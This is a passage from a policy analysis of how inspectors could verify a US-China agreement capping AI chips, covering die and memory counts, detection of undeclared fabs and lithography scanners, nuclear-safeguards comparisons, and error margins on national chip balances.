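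If Epoch is right, counting stacks misses half of Huawei's output. To build 10,000 950PRs in secret, a state would need about 1.6 million gigabytes of LPDDR, the amount in roughly 130,000 phones with 12 gigabytes each. CXMT could supply that without anyone noticing. The slower memory makes the 950PR less suitable for training large models, but it uses the same compute die as the 950DT. A plant could declare dies for one version and package them as the other, so inspectors need to count the two together.

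Dies in storage are another weakness. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to finish 805,000 Ascends in 2025 and said it could have made 1.175 million if it had had enough memory. Elsewhere they estimated that SMIC's own output that year was enough dies for nearly 1.5 million chips. If Huawei kept the surplus, it could have entered 2026 with dies for about 370,000 to 700,000 more chips. A low memory supply shows only that these dies have not become chips yet. Unless inspectors have sealed the dies, a later delivery of smuggled memory could let Huawei turn them into hidden chips within a few months.

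The check will weaken further as domestic memory production grows. Ten thousand hidden 950DTs would need 50,000 stacks, which is 2.5 percent of the 2 million that Patel and colleagues forecast for CXMT in 2026. They say China could eventually make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of its DRAM wafers. At 20 million stacks a year, the same diversion would be 0.25 percent of output.

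Inspectors will also lose an independent record, because no foreign seller keeps a count of CXMT's memory as Samsung does of the old stacks.

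## Finding undeclared fabs and chipmaking tools

Inspectors can count wafers, memory and finished chips only at plants they know about. A state could avoid these counts by building another fab and leaving it out of its declaration. Foreign intelligence services would probably notice a large advanced fab before it had made many chips. They could miss a small one, which might still make enough chips to exceed a limit of a few thousand hidden chips within weeks of its first output.

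### What gives a fab away

A large advanced fab takes two years or more to build, and satellites can follow the work. Its cleanroom, the dust-free hall that holds the machines, can cover tens of thousands of square metres. The foundations are unusually solid because vibration would blur the patterns on the wafers. The site also has electrical substations, water-treatment works, chemical stores and often a tall column that extracts nitrogen from the air. The plant gives off heat day and night, so it should be detectable by two methods that, according to Baker, analysts use to look for secret nuclear plants: taking infrared images and searching for roofs where snow does not build up.

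They would also pick out data centres. The table compares a large fab with a data centre that draws the same power. The figures are approximate because both kinds of plant vary widely.

| | Large advanced fab | Data centre with about 80,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 100 megawatts | About 100 megawatts |
| Water | 10 million litres a day or more, much of it purified on site | From very little to several million litres a day, depending on the cooling |
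| Gas | Constant nitrogen supply, plus toxic and flammable gases | Little except fuel for backup generators |
| Waste | Acids and fluoride in the wastewater, chemical fumes | Mostly heat |
| Main deliveries | Hundreds of specialised machines from a few makers | Thousands of servers from many assemblers |
| Permanent staff | Often 1,000 or more, including scarce specialists | Usually a few hundred at most |

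Gas, chemicals and machines would distinguish a fab from a data centre, but electricity use would not. A data centre is also quicker to set up. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that China could convert substations at aluminium mills to supply data centres in less than six months. A state could save time on a fab in a similar way only if it already had a suitable cleanroom, for example in an older chip plant.

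All these signs are fainter at a small plant, and a plant can be very small and still matter. Scanners, the lithography machines that print the patterns, set the pace of production. At the rates used earlier for a declared fab (250 wafers an hour and 70 exposures per wafer), one scanner can finish about 2,000 wafers a month. Industry insiders put the yield from China's way of making advanced chips at about 40 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. For the Ascend 950, with 143 two-to-a-chip dies on each wafer and a packaging yield of 80 percent, that gives:

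> 2,000 wafers × 143 dies × 0.4 ÷ 2 × 0.8 = about 46,000 chips a month

Those chips would have the computing power of about 23,000 H100s, so a single scanner could make enough chips to reach a limit of 5,000 H100s in a week. The secret line would also need dozens of other machines, as well as memory and packaging. But it might draw only 5 to 10 megawatts, like an ordinary factory. A satellite analyst could easily overlook it in an industrial district that already has several chip plants.

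### Baker's three checks and Shavit's condition

Baker proposes three ways to detect an undeclared fab. States would look for construction using national technical means, which are their own satellites and other remote sensing. Inspectors would monitor fab suppliers' sales for machines and materials that no declared plant had ordered. Challenge inspections, made at short notice, would then settle another party's suspicions about a particular site.

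No check is enough by itself. A satellite image or an unusual sale rarely proves anything. A challenge inspection can prove a great deal, but only if inspectors know where to go. Satellites could miss a small production line, so inspectors would have to find many sites through suppliers' sales.

Shavit's whole scheme depends on other countries being able to detect each new fab, for instance through the supply chain for lithography equipment. If they can, he writes, an international body can monitor every fab. That supply chain is a sensible place to look because every advanced fab needs lithography scanners and very few companies make them.

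A chip agreement could borrow a rule from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which required Iran to notify the UN Security Council of a wide range of nuclear-related imports and get its approval. Baker calls this the deal's one novel monitoring mechanism. If the same rule applied to lithography scanners, importing one without approval would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not need to prove what the machine had made. But the rule would not cover machines that China builds.

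### The scanners that ASML sold

Most of China's advanced chipmaking depends on ASML's immersion scanners, which shine deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns in one exposure, but the Dutch government blocked the first sale of one to China in 2019. ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer there, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025).

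The United States restricted exports of other chipmaking equipment in October 2022. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls in May and June 2023. The Dutch controls covered the best DUV scanners. Chinese companies kept buying what they still could. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times.

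IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are thought to be running. Another estimate is 340 or more, which is more than double the number at the end of 2023.

ASML presumably knows the exact number and where it delivered each machine. An inspectorate with that information could try to find all 340, which is far more practical than counting millions of dies. But it would have to find very nearly all of them, because three missing scanners, less than 1 percent of the total, could make the equivalent of almost 70,000 H100s a month at the rate above.

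A delivery address can soon be out of date. Patel and colleagues point out that a buyer can have a machine sent to a warehouse and later move it into any fab. Buyers can also resell machines, and Reuters found that auctions in China were still selling older ASML lithography equipment in October 2025.

Servicing can keep the list current. Scanners need spare parts, software updates and regular maintenance, much of which ASML provides. When its engineers visit a machine, they confirm its location in a service report written independently of the Chinese government. If a scanner's owner stops ordering parts, inspectors have reason to check whether the machine is idle, dismantled or maintained by someone else.

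The United States may soon end this servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would stop ASML from selling most DUV machines to China and from maintaining those already there. As of early December 2026, Congress had not decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill. The act might well slow China's production of AI chips, as its supporters want, but ASML would also lose track of the machines it now services.

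A pseudonymous lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that the scanners would then probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese toolmaker, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. For verification, it would be better to let ASML keep servicing the scanners and require it to tell the inspectorate about every visit. China might object that this would turn ASML's engineers into inspectors.

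ASML's list would also leave out immersion scanners made by Nikon, its Japanese competitor, so an inspectorate would need Japanese sales records as well.

### Scanners made in China

Foreign sellers have no sales records for scanners that Chinese companies build, so Shavit's condition becomes harder to meet as Chinese toolmakers improve. They have already made progress in other equipment, and Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Lithography has been the hardest area for them to catch up in.

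That may be changing. In *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, Potkin reported in July 2026 that Aishengna had begun producing immersion scanners. The company has two state-owned shareholders and no website. According to Potkin's single unnamed source, it has absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a long-established Chinese lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a newer one. A day earlier, the news site The Information reported that an unnamed state-backed company in Shanghai planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC and the memory maker CXMT among the first customers.

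These machines may not work well enough for mass production. Potkin's source said that they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's, and JP Morgan's analysts warned that a handful of scanners does not prove reliability over thousands of wafers. Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that years after an earlier Chinese claim of this kind, he has yet to hear of that machine being used in mass production.

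However, a secret project could make do with a poor machine. If Aishengna meets its targets, China will have about 25 domestically made scanners by the end of 2027, equal to 7 percent of the 340 DUV machines now in its fabs. Even at half the speed assumed for an ASML machine, one of them could make the equivalent of more than 11,000 H100s a month.

Chinese scanners still contain foreign parts that inspectors could trace. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have come from old ASML scanners, so a scanner missing from ASML's list could have been used for parts in a Chinese one. Inspectors should ask to see the remains of any scanner that its owner says it has dismantled, and compare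 the lenses with Zeiss's records.

Ownership is also unclear. Yuliangsheng was spun out of SiCarrier, an equipment maker that the Financial Times says has close technical and business ties to Huawei. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, but the paper's sources say Huawei is investing across the lithography industry and helping its suppliers get their machines into fabs. SMIC is testing Yuliangsheng's scanner, and Huawei is testing it on its own production lines.

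An agreement could treat toolmakers like fabs, requiring China to declare every factory that assembles scanners and allowing inspectors to record each machine as it leaves. Baker suggests cameras and perimeter monitoring at especially centralised suppliers. Perimeter monitoring would work better at scanner factories than at fabs, because scanners are much harder to smuggle out than dies. But a state willing to hide a fab might also hide the factory that equips it.

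### The extreme-ultraviolet prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project said that a team of former ASML engineers had finished it early that year by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The account rests on unnamed sources, and the Chinese authorities did not comment.

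Progress since then seems modest. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026).

That autumn a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source, which is only one part of a scanner. The company claims an output of just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that Langdao did not switch the device on at the show and that nobody outside the company has verified its performance. Some ASML machines started out with 125 to 150 watts, which was still far too little for mass production. Their power was measured further along the light's path, where less of the light remains.

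Outside experts doubt that China can develop a commercially viable machine within a decade, and UDN reports analysts' estimates that catching up with current technology will take ten to fifty years. These forecasts may be compatible with the 2030 target, because making a few working chips on a prototype is much easier than running a machine around the clock. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019.

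A secret fab would not need EUV, since SMIC already makes the Ascend 950's dies without it. How China kept the project secret matters more to a verifier. Recruits received identity cards in false names and had to use those names at work. Networks of intermediary companies sometimes concealed who was buying the parts. Huawei's semiconductor staff often slept on site during the week.

Some traces were still visible from outside. Two Chinese employees of ASML in the Netherlands said Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since 2020. A team led by ASML's former head of light-source technology had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An inspectorate could look for clues like these, which suggest that a research programme exists but don't reveal where it is.

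### Plants that outsiders linked to Huawei

China's recent chip projects give some idea of how long such secrets last. The dates in the table show when news organisations reported each one. Intelligence services may have known earlier.

| Project | Starting point | First press reports | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's network of fabs | Negligible equipment purchases in 2022 | 2023 or earlier | Under two years |
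| EUV prototype | Completed in early 2025 | December 2025 | Most of a year after completion |
| Aishengna's scanners | Company founded in August 2023 | July 2026 | Almost three years |

The fab network was by far the largest of these and came to light fastest relative to its size. Patel and colleagues credit Nikkei Asia, a 2023 Bloomberg report and a later letter from the US House committee on China, and they added to this work by studying satellite images and tracing who owned the companies. They do not say when anyone first spotted each plant. The network bought so much equipment that it would have been hard to miss, especially since they estimate that more than half came from American companies. A single hidden production line would have a far smaller effect on those companies' accounts.

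Finding these buildings did not show what they were for. Satellite images show Pengjin's site across the street from PXW, for example, but Pengjin was officially a start-up working with gallium nitride, a material for power electronics. Patel and colleagues think it belongs to Huawei's network, though they say their ownership chart is incomplete.

A state that wanted to make AI chips secretly might prefer to use a known fab that officially makes other chips. China has many fabs that could hide this production. It makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, using the same kind of DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips. Analysts cannot distinguish a 28 nm plant from a 7 nm one in satellite images if both use the same kind of scanner.

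An agreement could require China to declare every plant that has an immersion scanner, whatever the plant makes and whoever owns it. Inspectors could then visit Pengjin without first having to prove a connection to Huawei. They would have many more plants to cover, but most would need only a short visit to check the wafers. Failing to declare a plant with a scanner would breach the agreement, even if the plant had never made an AI chip.

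### How nuclear inspectors found undeclared sites

The IAEA has faced the same problem with nuclear sites, and it has rarely been the first to find a secret one. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities.

| State | How the investigation started |
|---|---|
| North Korea | The United States told the IAEA about suspect sites |
| Iran | Intelligence agencies tipped off the IAEA about the first two sites, and Iran reported a third shortly before Western governments announced it |
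| Syria | Western agencies identified a reactor after Israel had bombed it, and then three more suspect sites |
| Iraq | After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors powers far beyond their usual ones |

Intelligence tips were thus the main or only reason the IAEA began investigating in three of the four states, and its own ordinary procedures were not the main reason in any of them. The Iranian case is disputed because many people credit a dissident group with revealing the first two sites, but the information came from outside the agency either way.

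Four states are a small sample, and it contains only facilities that somebody eventually found. Almost none of these states had an Additional Protocol in force. This supplementary agreement makes it much easier for the IAEA to visit undeclared sites. Under the older rules, the agency could ask for a special inspection, but in practice it first needed credible evidence of a violation. It did not carry out a special inspection in Syria after the Israeli bombing.

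Even with wider access rights, the inspectors would still have needed to know where to go. Baker quotes Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, who writes that the Additional Protocol tends to work only if national intelligence agencies or whistleblowers provide a lead.

Even without intelligence support, a chip inspectorate would have one advantage over the IAEA. The uranium supply chain is spread over many places, whereas nearly all of China's working immersion scanners still come from a very small number of foreign companies. Inspectors could use those companies' sales and service records to notice a missing machine. They could also question the owner, and even a false answer might be useful. For example, Syria told the IAEA that one suspicious material was for radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents described it as material for filtering acid.

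This advantage would shrink with every scanner built in China. To find a small fab equipped entirely by an undeclared Chinese toolmaker, the inspectorate would have little besides commercial satellite images and whistleblowers, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that none existed. It would need tips, and many would come from the United States, which also has commercial and military reasons to look inside Chinese fabs. The agreement should therefore let any party submit evidence and let the inspectorate check that evidence against its own records before deciding on a visit. But requiring proof of a violation before a visit would make challenge inspections as rare as the IAEA's special inspections.

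A visit could be worthwhile even if the state had advance notice. The Additional Protocol allows inspectors into some sites at 24 hours' notice, and even a week would hardly be long enough to strip a fab of its scanners, gas lines and water-treatment works. But the state could easily remove the finished wafers in that time, so inspectors might be able to prove that a secret fab had existed without knowing how many chips it had made.

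## How many chips could remain unaccounted for

Inspectors will get slightly wrong figures even if they can enter every declared fab, search for secret ones and read Huawei's accounts. To estimate how many chips could still be hidden, they have to give each figure in the national balance a margin of error and then combine the margins.

### Two national balances

The table does this for China and for an importer in the Gulf. China's opening stock is ChinaTalk's estimate, and its production is Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026. The importer's 35,000 chips are the number that American licences allow G42 or Humain to buy. All the other figures, including every margin, are assumptions. Each margin should contain the true figure 95 times out of 100.

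| Term | China (chips) | Margin | Importer (chips) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 4,800,000 | 2%, or 96,000 | 20,000 | 1%, or 200 |
| Imports | 100,000 | 10%, or 10,000 | 35,000 | 1%, or 350 |
| Domestic production | 1,500,000 | 1%, or 15,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Exports | 20,000 | 5%, or 1,000 | 1,000 | 5%, or 50 |
| Retired or destroyed | 100,000 | 5%, or 5,000 | 500 | 5%, or 25 |
| Confirmed by inspectors | 6,250,000 | 0.1%, or 6,250 | 53,300 | 0.1%, or 53 |
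| Unaccounted for | 30,000 | | 200 | |

The 2 percent margin on China's opening stock is optimistic because estimates of smuggled chips differ widely. The 0.1 percent margin on confirmed chips is easier to achieve, since a random check of about 3,000 chips that found none missing would be enough.

If the errors are independent, some figures will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. The combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squares:

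> China: √(96,000² + 10,000² + 15,000² + 1,000² + 5,000² + 6,250²) ≈ 98,000 chips
>
> importer: √(200² + 350² + 50² + 25² + 53²) ≈ 410 chips

Because the margins are squared before they are added, the largest one accounts for most of the combined margin. Measuring China's production perfectly would reduce the combined margin only from 98,000 to 97,000, while measuring the opening stock perfectly would reduce it to 20,000. Inspectors should therefore put most of their first-year effort into the opening stock.

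China's 30,000 missing chips are well within the margin, so they could be clerical errors or a secret stock. If inspectors want a 95 percent chance of catching a diversion and no more than a 5 percent chance of a false accusation, the balance can detect only diversions of about 1.7 times the margin or more. That is 165,000 chips in China and 690 in the importing country.

Public data leave a wider gap. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest but would leave about a million, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. They refer to chips, but the total matches the 20 million H100-equivalents that designers have sold, so the figures are probably in H100-equivalents.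 They also treat the million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That is valid only if the 20.2 million includes every chip ever made, and it would not include chips from an undeclared fab.

### Errors that do not cancel

The square-root rule fails when one mistake affects many figures. Suppose inspectors estimate that China finishes 125,000 chips a month, with a margin of 1 percent, or 1,250 chips, on each month's figure. If the monthly errors are independent, the margin for the year is 1,250 × √12, or about 4,300 chips. But if the inspectors' assumed yield makes every monthly figure 1 percent too low, collecting more data does not correct the mistake, and the error for the year is 15,000 chips. After five years, the margin is about 9,700 chips in the first case, and the error is 75,000 in the second.

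A wrong yield can also cause errors in more than one term of the balance. If inspectors used the same yield to reconstruct the 2.4 million domestic chips in the opening stock, a 1 percent mistake would hide 24,000 of those as well as 15,000 new ones. Because the two errors have the same cause, they add up to 39,000 chips, rather than the 28,000 that the square-root rule would give.

Cheating is the most serious case, because a dishonest government would skew every figure it controls in the same direction. Inspectors who suspect this should add the margins directly, which raises China's total from 98,000 to 133,000. Baker notes that each check needs a stricter limit than the agreement as a whole, or the tolerated errors will add up to more than the agreement allows. If the national limit were 10,000 chips and inspectors relied on four equally accurate checks, each could miss 5,000 chips if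 the errors were independent, but only 2,500 if a state could exploit all four at once.

### What the missing chips could train

A 1 percent error is 15,000 chips on China's annual production and 350 on the importer's licensed chips. The time that those chips would need for a training run is:

> training time = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

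If each chip is rated at 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed, 15,000 chips perform 4.8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. They would finish a run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that the MIRI draft allows, in about 2.4 days. The table also includes speeds closer to those of current chips.

| Missing chips | Speed of each chip (operations a second) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
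|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000, China | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 days | 240 days |
| 15,000, China, all Ascend 950s | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 days | 390 days |
| 350, importer | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 100 days | 28 years |
| 350, importer, all Blackwells | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 33 days | 9 years |

The speed of 8 × 10¹⁴ is about right for Huawei's older Ascend 910C. On 16-bit numbers, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, and Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips are roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100. So China's error is 43 times the importer's in number of chips, but about nine times in computing power. If the American licences turn out to cover 35,000 modules with two processors each, the importer's error doubles to 700 chips and its training times halve.

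These times could also be too long. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training, which gives an H100 about three times the useful speed of the chips in the first row. But the table assumes that fast links connect all the chips, so a state that scattered them over many buildings would probably have to wait longer.

A 1 percent error is too large for either country if the agreement has to prevent a run of 10²⁴ operations, because even the importer's 350 Blackwells could finish one in a month. If it only has to prevent runs of 10²⁶ operations, the same error still matters for China but hardly matters for the importer. Baker assumed in 2023 that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. At the speed in the first row, 10,000 chips would complete almost exactly 10²⁶ operations in a year.

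### The same problem with plutonium

Nuclear inspectors call the gap between the recorded and the measured stock "material unaccounted for". The IAEA compares this gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can't rule out that a state could make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg.

The gap is hardest to keep small at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. SRS Watch (2023), a campaign group, cites an estimate by Japan's power companies that Rokkasho would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity. WISE International, another campaign group, puts it at about nine tonnes. A one percent error in measuring that output would be 66 to 90 kg, or eight to eleven significant quantities. To keep the error to one significant quantity (8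 kg), inspectors would have to measure the plutonium to within about 0.1 percent.

CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reports in *Data* that Japan's smaller plant at Tokai separated 259 kg in 2004. A 1 percent error there would be 2.6 kg, a third of a significant quantity. The same percentage error is tolerable at Tokai but alarming at Rokkasho, just as it is tolerable for the importer but alarming for China. CNIC adds that a gap below one significant quantity each year can exceed it over several years. Errors of 2.6 kg a year would do so in four years if they all went the same way.

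WISE argues that the IAEA would struggle to tell a 1 percent diversion at Rokkasho from routine discrepancies. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* quotes an American government office's judgement that the IAEA had not shown it could safeguard large plants. Both groups oppose the plant, but Ehinger and Johnson (2009), who expected the safeguards at Rokkasho to succeed, also describe serious measurement problems in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*.

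The first precise measurement at Rokkasho takes place in a tank of dissolved fuel. Engineers had built an exact copy of the tank to learn how it behaved, but when they tested the real one, air collected under sheaths around its measuring tubes and made the pressure readings wrong. The operator had to cut off the sheaths, at great cost. If nobody had noticed, the fault could have affected every batch. At Tokai, analysts found that the differences between shipped and received amounts had a separate bias for each type of reactor. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that operators must estimate the random and systematic errors of their measurements and keep those estimates up to date. A fab could do the same for its yields, with separate figures for each chip design.

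Because such precision is difficult, the IAEA supplements the count with containment and surveillance. Inspectors measure a container, seal it and point a camera at the store. If nobody has broken the seal or tampered with the camera, they can rely on the old measurement instead of repeating it. Around 1990, a group of more than 50 experts recommended two such systems for material that is hard to reach. Process instruments also help. At a small German plant, inspectors recorded readings from 25 tanks and used them to resolve discrepancies. Falsifying all those readings consistently would have taken the operator a lot of work.

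Seals and cameras don't reduce the 66 kg error in the count, but a thief would have to get the plutonium past them as well as keep the loss within the error. CNIC objects that the material balance is still the core of the system, which is fair because a camera shows only what it is pointed at.

Chips are easier to account for than dissolved plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can count them individually. The 1 percent error in China's production would come mostly from an uncertain yield, and it could shrink a great deal if fabs had to account for every die, working or not. Inspectors also need somewhat less precision. A limit of 5,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.6 percent of China's annual production, while 8 kg of plutonium is about 0.1 percent of Rokkasho's annual output.

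### Hidden chips over five years

The balance so far covers one year. If each year's production count has a small error, the newly missed chips soon matter more than those already hidden when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement keeps control of all new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when it begins, but this would require a perfect production count.

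Suppose inspectors miss 100,000 chips in the opening stock, close to China's margin in the first table, and then miss 15,000 new chips a year because they use the wrong yield figure. Suppose also that 5 percent of all hidden chips fail each year. The surviving chips also become outdated. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that each year's new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, which makes them easier to hide. The last two columns therefore count each chip in proportion to its work per watt, with a brand-new chip counting as one.

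| End of year | Chips left from opening stock | Chips left from later production | Opening stock, in new chips | Later production, in new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 15,000 | 59,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 90,000 | 29,000 | 35,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 | 86,000 | 43,000 | 21,000 | 29,000 |
| 4 | 81,000 | 56,000 | 12,000 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 77,000 | 68,000 | 7,000 | 34,000 |

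By the end of the third year, the missed production is worth more than what remains of the opening stock, and after five years it is worth almost five times as much. Growing output would widen the gap. If Chinese production doubled every year, the same 1 percent error would leave 240,000 chips uncounted in the fifth year alone.

An old chip doesn't slow down, and as algorithms improve, it can do more than it could when it was new. This example suggests that inspectors could worry less about the opening stock as it ages, but only because the example compares old chips with new ones.

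Scher and Thiergart cite a threefold yearly reduction in the computation needed for the same result. At that rate, the 77,000 chips that survive five years could do what would have taken about 19 million at the start. Even if the agreement's limits on research slowed progress to 20 percent a year, the surviving chips could do what would have taken about 190,000. With 5 percent of chips failing each year, the hidden stock becomes more useful over time if progress is faster than about 5.3 percent a year.

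The right comparison depends on the agreement's purpose. If the parties fear that a rival will pull ahead of them, the old stock loses importance, because everyone else has newer chips and may have the same algorithms. If they fear that anyone will reach a particular dangerous capability, the old stock becomes more important. Scher and colleagues have the second fear and set their limit of 10²⁴ operations partly as a buffer against better algorithms. The buffer is small, because the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and one year of threefold algorithmic progress would let a state train its equal without exceeding the limit.

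The threefold rate may not last five years, and new algorithms may need more memory or faster links than old chips have. A secret project would also have to obtain the algorithms. Still, an agreement to stop dangerous development should not assume that hidden chips become useless with age. It should be just as careful with retired chips. Baker suggests that states could store these until they are obsolete and then destroy them, but with better algorithms they might never become obsolete enough.

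### The accuracy each limit requires

The table shows how accurate the count would have to be for four possible limits on hidden chips. It assumes that China makes the equivalent of 860,000 H100s a year, already has the equivalent of 1.9 million, and hides a typical mix of chips. The importer has 35,000 Blackwells, equivalent to about 87,500 H100s.

| Limit (H100-equivalents) | China, a year's production | China, opening stock plus a year's production | Importer, licensed chips |
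|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.002% | 0.0006% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.12% | 0.04% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 12% | 3.6% | more than all its chips |

These are the largest errors that fit within each limit. To detect a breach reliably, at the error rates used for the first balance, inspectors would need margins about three-fifths as large.

A limit of 16 cannot be achieved for a national total. It is equivalent to 32 Ascend 950s, which a fab can get from one good wafer, or six of the importer's Blackwells.

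If the limit is 1,000 unaccounted-for chips, the importer has a realistic chance of meeting it, because a seller's list of serial numbers can be accurate to within 1 percent. But China would need an almost exact count of every die it makes. An inspector who relied on a yield of 50 percent would have to know that yield to within 0.06 percentage points.

The importer can easily meet a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents. For China, the limit leaves room for an error of half a percentage point in the yield, but only if the figure for the opening stock is almost exactly right. The margin of 98,000 chips in the first balance is equivalent to about 43,000 H100s, more than four times the limit.

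But that balance would be accurate enough for a limit of 100,000. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would prohibit speeds above 10¹⁹ operations a second and another would prohibit speeds above 10²⁰. At the H100's 16-bit rating, these limits correspond to the speed of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, so negotiators may well consider limits of this size.

Satellite searches could also help with the larger limits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide it. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 would fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. This conclusion rests on a single study, whose software found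 every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller sites in its test. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a state that deliberately tried might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

With the margins in the first table, the balance alone has about a 64 percent chance of exposing a diversion of 100,000 Chinese chips. Adding a satellite search with an independent 50 percent chance of finding them would raise that to about 82 percent. But if the state split the chips among a hundred small sites, the search would largely miss them, and the combined chance would fall back towards 64 percent.

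## Whether the United States and China could be verified on equal terms

One argument for checking China more closely than the United States is that inspectors would have to enter Chinese fabs, because only Chinese companies hold the records of what those fabs make. The United States gets most of its AI chips from Taiwan, so inspectors could check it largely through other countries' invoices, as they would check Saudi Arabia.

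This argument is right about China but less convincing about the United States, because there it depends on Beijing trusting records kept by America's partners and on the United States making few AI chips at home.

### Whose records each government could use

The United States can already get some evidence about China's chips from foreign companies that China does not control. TSMC knows how many dies it made for Sophgo, Samsung knows how much memory it shipped to China before the export controls, and ASML knows where it delivered its scanners. China has no such access to the companies that supply the United States.

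| Records | Could Washington use them? | Could Beijing use them? |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's die sales | Yes, since American export rules already apply to TSMC | Only under a treaty |
| Memory sales by Samsung and SK Hynix | Probably, through South Korea | Only under a treaty |
| ASML's sales and service reports | Probably, through the Netherlands | Only under a treaty |
| Production at SMIC, Huawei and CXMT | Only under a treaty | Yes |
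| Production at plants in the United States | Yes | Only under a treaty |

Without a treaty, Washington could learn more about Chinese chips from company records than Beijing could about American ones. This advantage lies mostly in records of the past, and it will shrink as Huawei uses up its foreign dies and memory.

China can make up some of the difference from public sources. Nvidia, Microsoft and the other large American companies publish accounts, and journalists and researchers follow their data centres closely. Analysts have used such information to trace the owners of more than three-quarters of the world's AI chips. This information would be much less useful for finding chips that an American intelligence agency had bought in secret.

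A treaty could oblige TSMC to open its books to both sides, but Beijing might not believe them. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons, and TSMC relies on it for equipment and for most of its large customers. If Beijing suspected that Nvidia had sent 50,000 chips to a secret American project, it would want inspectors in TSMC's Taiwanese plants as well as copies of the invoices. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, so even the wording of such an arrangement would be difficult. There is a precedent, however, in the IAEA's inspections of nuclear plants in Taiwan, which is not a member of the agency.

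China dominates one part of the American supply chain, with 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to the Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, a Bloomberg report. That gives Beijing a way to put pressure on Washington, but very little information about American AI chips. AI dies are made of silicon, so nobody could work out how many the United States had from its gallium purchases.

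### AI chips made in the United States

American fabs are becoming more important. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell dies from TSMC's plant in Arizona. Intel has fabs in Arizona and Oregon and an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. Samsung has agreed to make AI chips for Tesla in Texas. Micron has made most of its high-bandwidth memory in Asia but is building memory fabs in Idaho.

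TSMC does not publish how many AI dies the Arizona plant makes. Even a small share of a large fab would matter, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the plant uses 1,000 wafers a month for Blackwells. A Blackwell contains two dies of about 800 mm² each, and the usual formula gives about 65 of them per wafer. If 70 percent work and packaging losses are ignored:

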